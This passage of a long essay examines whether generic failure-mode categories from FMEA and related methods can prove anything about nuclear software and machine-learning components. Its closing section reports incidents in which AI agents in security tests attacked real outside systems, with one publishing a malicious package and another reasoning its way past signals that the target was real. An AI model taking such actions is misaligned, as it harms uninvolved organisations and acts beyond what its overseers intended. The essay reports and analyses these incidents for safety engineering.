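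There is also no agreed threshold for how much weight is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the same framework to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, notes that practitioners have to propose thresholds for their own system and its risks. Neither difficulty matters for vacuous completeness. Its likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the prior, so its weight is zero, which is below any sensible threshold.

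### The list as a prompt

None of this is an objection to using the lists. Their defenders can say that a generic list is meant to prompt questions a team would otherwise have skipped, not to prove anything about the sign reader, and that working through it is evidence about how carefully the team looked.

This is a good defence. Nobody can observe a missing hazard, so much of the evidence that a list is complete has to come from how people searched. Engineers listing the sign reader's failures will probably start with missed and misread signs, because drivers complain about those. The category "output when none is due" prompts them to ask when the module might report a limit that doesn't apply to the car. They can then think of signs for exit lanes and signs on the backs of lorries, and add two rows to the worksheet that they might otherwise have missed.

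The categories can also expose earlier mistakes in the analysis. The *STPA Handbook* requires analysts to trace every unsafe control action to a hazard on their list. If they can't trace one, the handbook advises that they may have missed a hazard and should consider revising the list.

Specialists in safety arguments accept this kind of evidence. In the 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby write that evidence of "a well-accepted method of hazard analysis, performed diligently" might satisfy the claim to have identified all hazards. Greenwell and colleagues similarly make an exemption for a sufficiently exhaustive search.

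Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of teams whose systems turn out safe have worked through the list, and so have 80% of teams whose systems turn out unsafe. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so learning that a team has worked through the list raises the probability that its system is safe from a prior of 0.9 to 0.91. If only 30% of the teams with unsafe systems had worked through it, the ratio would be about 3.2 and the probability would rise to 0.97.

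A worksheet therefore supports a safety argument only to the extent that it separates careful teams from careless ones. A worksheet with an entry under every heading hardly does this, because a team can write "wrong value: module reports wrong limit" in a minute. Two hundred rows that name particular signs, road layouts and lighting conditions are much better evidence of care, since nobody could write them without studying the module.

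The evidence for safety comes from the rows and from the record of how the team produced them. The exhaustiveness of the categories adds rather little. A checklist of twenty things known to confuse cameras, such as glare, snow and stickers, is not exhaustive, but it might well prompt more useful rows than the four cells do. The four cells prevent a team from skipping an entire kind of failure, so a sensible team would use both.

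Applying the categories diligently to every function does not show that the team found every failure within each category. Bloomfield and Rushby separate claims about "something measured" from claims about "something useful", and require a justified theory to connect them. Here the measured claim is "We applied the categories to every function", and the useful claim is "We have found every dangerous way the module can fail". To get from the first to the second, the analysts need some reason to think that teams who work this way find nearly everything. That reason has to come from the record of such teams, not from the logic of the categories.

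Without that connection, hard work can make people overconfident. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance. They find it in the history of accidents and in everyday safety work. A team that has spent three weeks on a worksheet seems particularly prone to it, because its members remember all the questions they answered.

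HAZOP's long record in chemical plants is a reasonable basis for connecting a complete list to safety there. Analysts who apply a generic list to software or a neural network can't rely on that record, so they need some evidence of their own that the list works.

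## What nuclear regulators found with generic failure modes for software

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looked for evidence of this kind about software. Nuclear plants were replacing relays and analogue electronics with computers, including in the systems that shut down the reactor in an emergency. In 2008 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that the failure modes of these digital systems were not well understood, and the Commission told its staff to report on their progress in identifying them.

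In 2010, NRC staff interviewed specialists from NASA, universities and industry and brought them together for two days. This did not produce a list of failure modes that a regulator could use, so the staff read more than 150 documents and consulted more experts. They reported the results in *Identification and Analysis of Failure Modes in Digital Instrumentation and Controls*, which the NRC numbered Research Information Letter 1002.

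### Eleven lists compared

The staff collected eleven lists of failure modes, from sources that included the car industry, NASA's failure databases and the US electricity industry's research institute. As a baseline they chose a list from France's nuclear safety institute, the Institut de Radioprotection et de Sûreté Nucléaire (IRSN), which they judged the most informative. It has four items, each describing something a software module does wrong:

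1. The module fails to perform its function at the required time. It may finish too early, too late or never.
2. The module fails to perform its function with the correct value. The value may be zero, too low, too high or stuck at the previous one.
3. The module performs an unwanted function.
4. The module interferes with another module.

The first three items cover mostly the same failures as the four cells, except that silence mostly falls under timing. The fourth item covers side effects, which are hard to find because both modules may meet their specifications when engineers test them separately.

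The staff then tried to match the 57 entries on the other ten lists to these items. Some were easy to match, such as "spurious actuation", which is an unwanted function. Others fit two items. The advisory committee's list had an entry for a program that responds on time but incorrectly, and the staff could not tell whether this was a wrong value or an unwanted function.

They also classified "no response" from a program under timing but "no actuation signal when demanded" under value, although both describe a missing output. The baseline allows either, because it lists "never finishes" under timing and "zero" under value, and these can be the same event for an on/off signal.

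Sixteen of the 57 entries matched nothing. Four concerned interrupts and priorities, which determine when a processor suspends one task to run another, and most of these were too detailed to see at the level of the whole system. Two described causes instead of behaviour, and one concerned managing redundant equipment. Six described signals or contacts that stick in one position. The staff left these six out because their source covered only two-valued digital outputs, though several look like ordinary wrong values.

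The last three, erratic output and two entries for intermittent operation, are patterns over many demands. The staff added them when they combined the eleven lists into Set L, a list of nine modes.

| Set L | Nearest item in the baseline |
|---|---|
| No output upon demand | Wrong value |
| Output without demand | Unwanted function |
| Output value incorrect | Wrong value |
| Output at incorrect time | Wrong time |
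| Output duration too short or too long | None directly, but related to wrong time |
| Output intermittent | None |
| Output flutters | None |
| Interference | Interference |
| Byzantine behaviour (arbitrary behaviour in a distributed system) | Interference |

The first four modes are the four cells. The staff noted that, at any given moment, the next four could count as special cases of the first four, but listed them separately because their consequences or means of recovery could differ.

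### What the staff concluded about the list

Although Set L contains the four cells, the NRC staff do not claim that it is complete. They explain that a particular system may have other modes that deserve their own entry because their consequences are usefully different. The staff therefore wanted more than coverage. They wanted a list that would ensure a regulator reviewing an FMEA would notice any critical condition that nobody had analysed.

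Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center told them that for any moderately complex system "you can never be sure that you've got a comprehensive set". Three of the other experts also thought a complete set was unlikely to be identified. Holloway was talking about the particular ways a system can fail, so his statement does not contradict the proof for the four cells.

According to the staff, many aerospace and car companies use only two or three generic modes early in design: the function is not provided when required, is provided when not required, or is incorrect. The staff found that such a short list gives too little information to assure a safety system with more software and interconnections than regulators had experience with.

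The regulators thought the longer Set L could help engineers develop part of a system's design basis and diagnose a system whose performance was degrading. However, they concluded that it may not help anyone determine how safe a system is, because it might omit critical modes and because some or all of its modes might never occur in a given system. The second problem, which is close to vacuous completeness, would remain even if the list were complete.

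The staff added that a digital system can behave in undesired ways even when nothing fails, for example when working components interact in unintended ways. They decided to stop work on identifying failure modes and turned to broader methods of hazard analysis.

A short generic list can be both complete and informative for some equipment. The staff's example is the three-phase squirrel-cage induction motor, whose list includes open windings, shorted windings, worn bearings, a cracked housing, a sheared shaft and cracked rotor laminations. (The staff acknowledge that these are really failure mechanisms, so most belong in the cause column of an FMEA.) These motors differ greatly in size and speed, but they have the same main parts, work on the same principles and run in broadly similar conditions, so a list compiled from old motors also applies to new ones.

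Digital safety systems do not have this regularity, because their designs and conditions of use vary widely. Correcting a software fault also changes the system, unlike replacing a worn bearing in a motor, so failure records from the old version are much weaker evidence about the new one.

### Counting the possible faults

In *Suitability of Fault Modes and Effects Analysis for Regulatory Assurance*, a joint study by the NRC and IRSN, Betancourt, Birla and colleagues (2011) explain why the failure modes of software are so hard to list. Their example is the part of a protection system that decides whether to shut down the reactor. It typically reads more than 50 analogue measurements and converts each into one of more than 100 values. That gives more than 100^50 = 10^100 possible combinations of inputs, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the universe.

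For each combination of inputs, one answer (shut down, or don't) is right and the other is wrong. So at least 10^100 faulty programs give the wrong answer for exactly one combination. If *N* is the number of combinations, 2^*N* − 1 programs are wrong for at least one of them. If the program's answer can also depend on past inputs, the number of faulty programs is unlimited, because delaying the error by one more clock tick always makes a new faulty program.

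A computer that checked 10^10 combinations a second would need at least 10^90 seconds to check them all, far longer than the universe's age of about 4 × 10^17 seconds.

Generic lists put faults into groups, and Betancourt and colleagues consider grouping software faults by cause, with categories such as an unspecified requirement, a requirement that developers translated incorrectly, or a function that nobody asked for. They point out that "unspecified requirement" does not define any behaviour, whereas "stuck open" defines a specific behaviour for a relay, which an engineer can follow through the wiring.

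They also consider grouping faults by effect, using the four baseline items. A late result from one module may be catastrophic or harmless, depending on how the computer schedules the others. Analysts who cannot trace the effect have to assume that the safety function is lost. If they assume this in every row, the worksheet shows only that a huge number of faults could cause the system to fail.

The difficulty of grouping software faults matters more than the number of possible inputs or faults. Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, can cover 10^100 inputs without listing them. A short list of faults would be enough if all the faults in a group had the same effect. This is why FMEA works well on relays, but it works poorly on software because faults in the same group can have different effects.

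### Four software faults

Betancourt and colleagues illustrate their argument with four cases, including a small loss-of-coolant accident at the Bruce-4 reactor in Canada in January 1990. The computer controlling the reactor's refuelling machine paused one routine to deal with a minor fault elsewhere in the plant, then resumed at the wrong place in the program. The machine, which was locked onto a fuel channel, released its brake and dropped its refuelling assembly by about 0.9 metres, damaging both the assembly and the channel. Betancourt and colleagues classify this as interference between modules.

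The same month, a misplaced statement in a program caused a failure in one of AT&T's telephone switching systems and a major outage across the United States. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket lost all its guidance information 37 seconds after the start of the main engine ignition sequence, because its software had tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. The rocket then destroyed itself. The study classifies both failures as wrong values.

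The remaining case was a fault that engineers discovered in 2005 at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in the United States, where several redundant channels monitored the reactor core. If the redundant input cards in a channel failed, that channel was supposed to trip, or signal for a shutdown. After a software update, it would instead have kept using the last good value, which could have hidden a real need to shut down. All the channels had the same defect.

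The study traces this case to a specification mistake and assigns it to none of the four modes. The case would fit easily into Set L as "no output upon demand". The table compares a row that an analyst could have written from the generic list with one that describes the actual fault.

| Column | Generic row | Row describing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Trip the channel when required | Trip the channel when its redundant inputs have failed |
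| Failure mode | No output upon demand | Channel continues with the last good value |
| Cause | Software fault | Mistranslated requirement in an update |
| Effect | This channel does not trip | No channel with failed inputs trips |
| Control | The other channels | Test each channel with its redundant inputs failed |

The generic row is correct, and an analyst could have written it before the software existed. But the control it lists might not work, because a common cause could make the inputs fail in several channels at once. The backup electronics in the functional row for the satellite motor had the same weakness.

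Betancourt and colleagues go further and conclude that FMEA could not have found any of the four faults. This seems too strong, because an engineer working through a generic list might have asked what would happen if the Ariane number were too high, and discovered that it would not fit. Betancourt and colleagues also object that FMEA does not examine source code, but the NRC staff describe a version by Nathaniel Ozarin that does, by tracing what happens when a variable takes an unintended value. Four known failures also can't show how often FMEA works, because they leave out the faults that analysts caught early.

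### Where analysis has helped

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) analysed the software of a digital reactor protection system, beginning with its own version of HAZOP. From the results, it identified failure to shut down the reactor on demand as the most critical hazard. It then applied fault tree analysis to a small, critical module, working backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. According to the study, this revealed a defect that testing and formal verification had both missed.

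The two NRC documents attribute what seems to be the same discovery to different methods. A footnote in Research Information Letter 1002 attributes it to software FMEA, while the joint study attributes it to fault tree analysis. The joint study is probably correct, because it describes the steps in detail and cites a KAERI paper titled *Fault Tree Analysis of KNICS RPS Software*. Either way, the discovery is weak evidence for generic lists, since KAERI was looking for ways the logic of one module could lead to one named hazard. According to the NRC staff, KAERI does not claim that the method would scale to large systems.

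There is better evidence that generic lists are useful during development. The staff describe how Lutz and Woodhouse applied software FMEA to 24 modules on two spacecraft during requirements analysis. They asked whether data could be absent, incorrect, badly timed or duplicated, and checked events for abnormal halts, omissions, wrong logic and wrong timing or order. They found the method feasible and useful for a large, well-documented system, though tedious and dependent on how well the analyst knew the subject.

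The labour required limits how detailed a software FMEA can be. Peter Goddard, who developed software FMEA techniques for car electronics, estimated that if an analysis of the software's overall design takes six weeks of labour, a detailed analysis of the code will probably take six or seven months. The NRC staff found six distinct versions of software FMEA and no sound technical basis for requiring plant operators to use any of them.

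### A wrong result that looks right

Ristord and Esmenjaud used a different kind of generic list in the safety case for refurbishing instrumentation at Tihange 1, a Belgian reactor. The NRC staff give its five general modes for the operating software:

1. The operating system stops.
2. The program stops with a clear message.
3. The program stops without a clear message.
4. The program runs and produces obviously wrong results.
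5. The program runs and produces results that are wrong but look correct.

This list sorts failures by what an observer could notice. A monitoring device can detect that a program has stopped, and an operator can see that a result is absurd. Neither can detect the fifth kind of failure, so protection has to come from something else, such as a second system that calculates the answer differently. The four cells don't give these failures their own category.

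However, the fifth mode is very broad. It covers the last good value at Palo Verde, which would have looked correct, but also many other plausible wrong values with different causes. Ristord and Esmenjaud also defined the correct behaviour of each block of instructions and derived more specific faults from it, such as never reaching its exit, exceeding its time limit or changing variables that it should leave alone.

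### Lists for risk models

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Failure Modes Taxonomy for Reliability Assessment of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2015) distinguishes plausible from implausible wrong behaviour in the same way. A task group of risk modellers and control-system experts wrote it for probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates how likely accidents are by combining the probabilities of smaller failures.

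A very short list of failure modes may be enough for a risk model. Holmberg, Authén and Amri (2012) give two main modes, loss of a function and a spurious function, in *Development of best practice guidelines on failure modes taxonomy for reliability assessment*, an early overview of the project. They argue that modellers can keep their definitions at a high level as long as they capture the relevant dependencies and can find reliability data. A risk model needs to cover whether the protection will work when needed and whether one cause could disable several units together, but often not which line of code was wrong.

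The usual practice at the time was to represent software by very few events, typically a single one in which all the redundant units lose all their functions at once. This is a simple way to allow for unidentified faults, but the model still depends on engineering judgment. For example, Holmberg and colleagues say that modellers need not assume more than one spurious signal at a time. That may well be reasonable for a particular design, but it does not follow from the list of two failure modes.

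The task group collected lists from twelve organisations and set nine criteria for its own. The modes should:

- have unambiguous definitions
- form a complete set
- fit into a hierarchy
- not overlap
- have supporting data, now or in the future
- be similar for similar components
- be detailed enough to reveal important dependencies
- suit the practice of risk modellers
- take account of defences that stop faults from spreading

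The group acknowledged that some of these conflict, especially the wish for a complete list and the wish for a usable one.

Its solution was to define failure modes at five levels of detail: the whole protection system, its redundant divisions, the processing units in each division, the modules in each unit, and the basic components. At the first three levels, it defined the modes generically and expected them to cover at least what a risk model needs. For modules and basic components, roughly where the entries begin to describe particular pieces of equipment, it gave many examples but did not claim that they were exhaustive.

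### Classifying failures after they happen

More recent work on operating records suggests that generic modes are easier to assign than causes. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, reviewed two sources of US data and found that digital failures still had no single agreed taxonomy. Among 1,580 event reports that plants filed with the NRC from 2016 to 2023, they identified 43 involving digital systems, 23 related to hardware and 20 to software. They found another 636 potentially digital failures in an industry database covering 1997 to 2023.

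The recurring failure modes in the industry database include failure to operate, loss of communication, lockup, incorrect output and spurious operation. Liu and colleagues consider them useful for deciding which failures to include in a risk model, because they connect the failed device to the plant function it may affect.

The causes were unknown for 433 of the 489 hardware-related events (88.5%) and 109 of the 178 software-related events (61.2%) in the industry database, with 31 events counted in both groups. Someone who sees a frozen display can record "lockup" immediately, but finding out why it froze takes an investigation. Without the cause, engineers can't tell whether other units have the same fault. Liu and colleagues conclude that the records need better documentation of causes, better identification of devices, and counts of demands or operating hours before analysts can routinely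 estimate the reliability of digital components as they do for other hardware.

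## Applying the categories to the outputs of AI models

Software in a reactor protection system has written requirements, so engineers can recognise when it fails. Few AI models have such requirements. The speed-limit sign reader comes close, because it has only two outputs and each has a correct value. It should therefore be among the AI components that the generic categories suit best.

### Speed limits and distances

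Campean and colleagues decide which categories apply to each output based on what kind of variable it is. The distance to the sign is a continuous variable, which can be wrong by any number of metres. The speed limit is a categorical variable, which takes one value from a fixed set such as 30, 50 or 80.

Two of the seven AIAG/VDA categories, degradation of function and exceeding function, don't apply to a categorical output such as a speed limit. A speed limit can't weaken gradually as a pump can. If its content is degraded, the module has reported the wrong limit, so Campean and colleagues class the failure as partial function. They drop exceeding function for the same reason. The reported distance to the sign can still have an exceeding function, for example when the module reports the right limit but places the sign too far away.

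They then add early function and compare the result with the classification by Avižienis and colleagues. For a categorical output such as the speed limit, the combinations of content and timing come out like this:

| | On time | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct limit** | No failure | Unintended or early function | No function or intermittent function |
| **Wrong limit** | Partial function | Unintended or early function | Unintended function |
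| **No limit** | No function | No function | No function |

Some of the labels are odd. For example, a wrong limit that arrives on time is labelled a partial function, but the same wrong limit arriving a moment late is labelled an unintended one. Still, every combination has a label, which supports the description of the list as complete.

From the list, a designer can see that the distance needs both an upper and a lower tolerance, and that the cruise control needs a rule for when it receives no speed limit. The designer also shouldn't trust a speed limit just because the distance that came with it is plausible.

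The list leaves out which limits the module confuses, in what conditions and how often. It also groups limits that are too high with limits that are too low under partial function, although they endanger the driver in different ways. The next step in the method is to mark the failure modes that could break the law or hurt someone. Campean and colleagues expect most of them to qualify, so the marking won't help much in setting priorities.

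Under one of their rules, if the input to a function is wrong, the analyst records a failure of the previous function in the chain. The analyst therefore records mud on the lens in the camera's rows. A sign half covered in snow is harder to assign, because the camera can deliver a perfect picture of it and the module may still misread it. To find cases like this, Campean and colleagues recommend a separate study of noise factors, meaning outside conditions that disturb the function. Most of the knowledge about snow, glare and stickers would enter the analysis through that study.

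Their case study was done on paper for a proposed feature. They report that the categories "have worked well", meaning that the categories fitted the module's outputs. They did not run a module and check whether the analysis had anticipated its mistakes.

They also suggest that software could generate the failure modes automatically from the data types that engineers record for each connection in a model of the system. This would save a lot of tedious work, but the software would produce the same list for a well-trained sign reader and a badly trained one, because their outputs have the same types.

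### Accurate outputs that cause harm

An analysis of failures can also miss hazards that arise when a model's output is correct. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies the ways a learned component's output can lead to a hazard, whether or not the component has failed.

Each output is judged in three ways. It is accurate if it is close enough to the true answer, or to the best answer under the training objective. It has failed if its error is larger than the requirements allow. It is unsafe if it crosses a safety threshold, which engineers derive from the safety limits of the whole system. An inaccurate output can still meet the requirements, and an accurate output can be unsafe.

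Smith and colleagues also separate expected performance, which resembles what developers saw when they validated the model, from unexpected performance. This gives four hazard contribution modes:

| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping module precisely locates old lane markings that no longer apply, and the car follows them into the next lane. |
| Expected with error | Nobody allowed for errors in the sensors, so the lane edge seems farther away than it is and the car drifts over it. |
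| Unexpected and accurate | A drone meets an aircraft head-on and banks left, which its training rewarded. The rules of the air require both to bank right, so they may collide. |
| Unexpected with error | A module fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background. |

The lane-marking and drone examples are the useful additions. An analyst who checked the lane-keeping module's output against the markings on the road would find no error. The Ministry of Defence's list covers similar cases in its entry for normal performance, but it doesn't point the analyst towards training data or training objectives.

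Smith and colleagues write that their list "is not intended to be complete". They describe it as a guide to thinking systematically and recommend using it alongside FMEA. They could have called it complete by construction, because the two distinctions cover every hazardous output as long as somebody can say what was accurate and what was expected.

The proposed safety case template relies on the four modes. Its argument is that if engineers have dealt with each mode, they have dealt with the component's whole contribution to a hazard. For accurate outputs that cause harm, the argument has two strands. The first requires evidence that each output is harmless when accurate, or that something blocks it once it passes the safety threshold. The second covers the causes, such as dangerous conditions missing from the training data.

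The four modes may be exhaustive, but Smith and colleagues admit that their list of causes is not. They also leave out interactions between components, though they note that a component's contribution to a hazard often depends on them. An engineer who used the template would still have to show that the causes were the right ones for a particular model.

### The European space handbook

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) contains a list designed to go straight into a worksheet. ECSS is a joint effort by the European Space Agency, national space agencies and industry to write common standards for space projects. It recommends a functional FMEA for systems that contain machine learning, and its sample table has these rows for a function such as "calculate pressure":

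- The function is not performed.
- The function is performed wrongly.
- The function is performed at the wrong time.
- There is too much input or output data.
- There is too little.
- A value is incorrect.
- A value is outside the specified range.
- The data has the wrong type.

The table ends with a row of dots, and the columns for causes and effects are blank because it is a template.

The rows about data help with the ordinary software around a model. The handbook's example of a wrong type is a 32-bit number where the software expects a 16-bit one, which is similar to the conversion error that led to the loss of the first Ariane 5. But none of the eight rows concerns learning, so an engineer could replace the neural network with a handwritten formula for pressure and keep the whole table.

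This follows from how ECSS sets up the analysis, which treats the model as the smallest unit of software and assumes that nothing relevant to safety happens during training. ECSS recommends going through the taxonomy step by step to find "all known possible failure modes". The word "known" limits this claim, since the taxonomy can sort the failures a team knows about but may not reveal others.

A worked example in the same handbook is much more informative. A model estimates a lunar lander's height so that the lander can fire its engines at the right moment. If the engines fire too late, the lander crashes, whereas firing too early wastes fuel but the lander will probably survive. ECSS suggests two likely causes: a failed distance sensor, or a range of input values that was too rare in the training data. One suggested control is a program that checks whether new data resembles the training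 data, as part of a "safety cage" of checks around the model.

The control follows from the direction of the error and the gap in the training data, neither of which appears in the eight rows. "The function is performed at the wrong time" covers both an error that causes a crash and one that wastes some fuel. The engineers who wrote the example identified the direction and the gap because they knew about both landers and machine learning.

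### A question about a medicine dose

The sign reader, the lane-keeping module and the lander each have a narrow task. A general-purpose language model does not. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to take for a headache. The usual advice for adults in Britain is one or two 500 mg tablets up to four times in 24 hours, which makes a maximum of 4 grams a day. The chatbot can fail in every one of the generic categories:

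| Category | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Loss | Gives no answer, or refuses and suggests asking a pharmacist |
| Degraded | Leaves out the daily maximum more often after an update |
| Intermittent | Gives the right dose nine times out of ten when asked the same question |
| Unintended | Orders tablets from an online pharmacy, which nobody asked it to do |
| Wrong | Says that three tablets at a time are fine |

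Some of these rows are easy to act on. A user can see that an answer is missing and read the packet instead. A developer can prevent unrequested orders by not connecting the chatbot to a pharmacy, or by requiring the user to confirm every purchase. Useful tests for the degraded and intermittent rows are to repeat a set of questions after each update and to ask each question several times.

But anyone harmed by a degraded or intermittent chatbot is harmed by a particular answer with wrong content. So nearly all the risk from the text itself ends up in the last row, which also covers these mistakes:

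- The chatbot gives the adult dose for a small child.
- It gives the dose for ibuprofen.
- It ignores the paracetamol in a cold remedy that the user has mentioned.
- It confuses a brand name with a different medicine sold under that name in another country.
- It gives the standard dose to someone who has already taken twenty tablets that day and needs urgent medical help.

These mistakes need different controls. The chatbot could ask for the patient's age before answering, which would help with the child but not with the brand name. Checking the dose against a medical database would catch the ibuprofen mistake but not the overdose, because the standard dose is in the database. A worksheet that lists only "wrong content" would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it that the mistakes need different controls.

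### Why the reference keeps moving

The sign reader's rows were vague too, but an analyst could at least tell which row a failure belonged in. Even that is difficult with the chatbot, because nobody has written down which answers are correct. Salay and Czarnecki, cited by Smith and colleagues, explain that engineers use machine learning largely for problems they can't specify, and might not need it if they could. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, likewise warn that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not suit machine learning.

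Whether a reply counts as a loss of function can depend on the user's situation. If a nurse asks a chatbot for the usual adult maximum dose and it replies, "I can't give you a dose. Please contact a doctor now," that is a loss of function. If the user has just taken twenty tablets, the same reply is roughly what the chatbot should say. Unintended function is also hard to judge, because a chatbot that adds a warning about alcohol has done something nobody asked for but many people would want.

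The four-cell proof assumes that a specification settles such questions. Some developers publish long documents on how their models should behave, but these mostly set out principles, which take judgment to apply to a particular conversation.

The context can also change whether an answer is safe. "Two tablets, up to four times a day" is fine for most adults, but it could be dangerous for someone who weighs 40 kilograms, has severe liver disease or is taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. STPA addresses this by stating the context of every unsafe command, which is practical for an aircraft's brakes because the number of relevant contexts is manageable. The chatbot's users differ in far more ways, and unlike the sign reader, which has a camera pointed at the road, the chatbot may never receive the fact that makes its answer dangerous.

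The cause column is also hard to fill in. If a pump delivers too little, an engineer can take it apart and find a worn seal. A chatbot that recommends the adult dose for a child has no worn part, and the same weights and calculation produced a good answer for the previous user. The model learned in training that this is a likely or well-rated reply to this kind of question, but here the reply is wrong.

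*Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building systems around machine-learned models, says that the models' mistakes are generally inevitable and generally cannot be understood or anticipated. It advises engineers to think of the models simply as unreliable components. On that view, listing "the model was trained badly" as a cause would be misleading, because well-trained models make mistakes too. But "the model works this way" could be listed as the cause in every row, so it doesn't help anyone choose between controls.

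### Whether models have failure modes

When a model works as trained but gives a wrong answer, it is not obvious that the model has failed. Engineers who write aviation standards have been arguing about this for several years.

In its concept paper on machine learning, the European aviation regulator, EASA, asks applicants to draw up a taxonomy of the ways their component can fail and to work out how each failure could be detected. If the safety assessment needs numbers, applicants must also estimate the probability of each failure mode. They choose measures of the model's performance, convert them into probabilities and add a margin, because models usually do worse on new data than on their training data. EASA concedes in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis "is challenging".

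The other view appears in slides on SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft standard for aircraft and air traffic systems that use machine learning. According to the slides, a deployed model "is software" that is either correct and qualified for use or incorrect and not qualified, and only the hardware running it can fail at random.

In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Pai (2023) wrote that the committees preparing the standard had split in the same way as people do over conventional software. Pai, one of the three engineers behind the hazard contribution modes, thought EASA was contradicting itself, because it holds that software has neither failure modes nor failure rates.

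The argument for the software view is that programs don't wear out. Every fault in a program is there on the first day, and the program fails whenever it receives an input that triggers one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) criticises the claim that software-based systems fail at random and that engineers can predict these failures with the statistics they use for hardware. In *Failure Modes in ML*, an earlier thread on the mailing list, Jones (2019) applied the same reasoning to AI, writing that learned models "are essentially programs", and that programs do not always behave as expected.

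The case for EASA's approach is that engineers designing the rest of the aircraft need to know what the model might output, whatever the reason. Developers of conventional software can try to fix each error they find, whereas developers of a learned model normally expect it to keep getting some inputs wrong and often know roughly how many.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "failure mode" means. Models have none if the term means a physical mechanism, such as a short circuit, but they do if it has its usual FMEA meaning of a way of failing that shows at the output. Even the slides from SAE International and EUROCAE describe machine learning safety as a matter of "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A model that qualifies as correct under the draft standard can therefore still produce wrong outputs, and someone has to work out how those would affect the aircraft.

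The objection to failure rates is stronger, because a model's failure rate is meaningful only for a stated mix of conditions. Suppose a sign-reading model misreads one sign in 1,000 in clear weather and one in 20 in snow. For a driver who sees 2% of signs in snow, the overall rate is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002, or about one sign in 500. For a driver who sees 30% of signs in snow, it is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.016, or about one in 64, even though the model is the same in both cars.

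EASA's approach partly allows for this. Applicants must define the conditions in which the model will operate, monitor whether the inputs stay within them, and look for regions where errors cluster. EASA also warns that its proposed error estimates are averages. An average over the stated conditions could still hide errors in snow.

For now the dispute has little effect on which systems can fly. EASA will initially accept only applications that keep machine learning out of the two most critical levels of software and hardware, and the draft standard has the same limit. EASA has since released for consultation a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

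Requiring probabilities affects how much a generic list can prove. "Wrong limit" is a correct entry for any sign reader, but "wrong limit, for at most one sign in 10,000 on the stated roads" is true of only some sign readers, and a test could show which. To write such an entry, the analysts have to decide what counts as wrong, collect representative signs and count the errors. This is much harder for the chatbot, since the analysts would first have to agree on the right answers.

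### Agents that attacked real systems

A language model that works as an agent can also run commands on computers, so the category "unintended function" covers unintended actions as well as unwanted text, such as a warning about alcohol. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests.

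In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target computer. The instructions described a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. One model published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target. A third realised that its target was real and stopped. According to Anthropic, the models stuck to their assigned exercises and did not try to hide what they did.

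A functional FMEA of these tests could have included the row "unintended function: the model does something that nobody asked for". The row would have been correct, but an analyst could have written it for any agent in any test. It does not identify the specific danger, which was a model attacking outsiders because it mistook them for part of the exercise.

It isn't even clear that the row fits. The instructions asked the models to break into something but didn't state which systems were in scope. An analyst could classify the attack on the real company as an unintended function, or as a wrong value because the model did the right kind of thing to the wrong target. The attack was plainly a failure judged against what the testers intended, although the instructions, read literally, hardly ruled it out.

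Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed as it learned more. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the three incidents then known as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault. They had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and had pursued the task recklessly even when it could cause harm. The label "unintended function" would have applied in both months, but it doesn't distinguish an operational failure, which calls for better isolation of the tests, from biased reasoning, which calls for changes to how Anthropic trains its models.

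Anthropic had seen milder forms of both behaviours before. For example, one model had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. The company therefore says that the incidents "do not represent categorically new failure modes". It also says that its testing before release "did not anticipate them". Its researchers knew the categories but had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope.

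In an FMEA, biased reasoning and recklessness are mostly causes, and the failure mode is an attack on an outside system. Lists of AI failures often mix causes with failure modes. Pai (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, made this point about an earlier list, in which some entries described how a component fails and others described faults in its development process. The distinction is useful here because the same attack could have other causes, such as an instruction with the wrong target.

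The generic list might still have prompted useful questions. A team that took "unintended function" seriously might have asked what would happen if the model acted on a system outside the exercise, and what would stop it. The team would have answered that the test environment had no internet access, and someone could have checked this by trying to load a web page from inside it. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

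But the team would have had to add a lot to the generic row to get the useful one, "the model acts on a system outside the exercise". Writing that row required knowing that the model could run commands over a network and that only the test setup kept it from reaching outside systems.

Anthropic later built a simulation of the most serious incident and tested several models in it. Claude Mythos 5, the model from the original incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures mean for the real world. Still, all three models would have had identical rows for "unintended function" despite their different rates.

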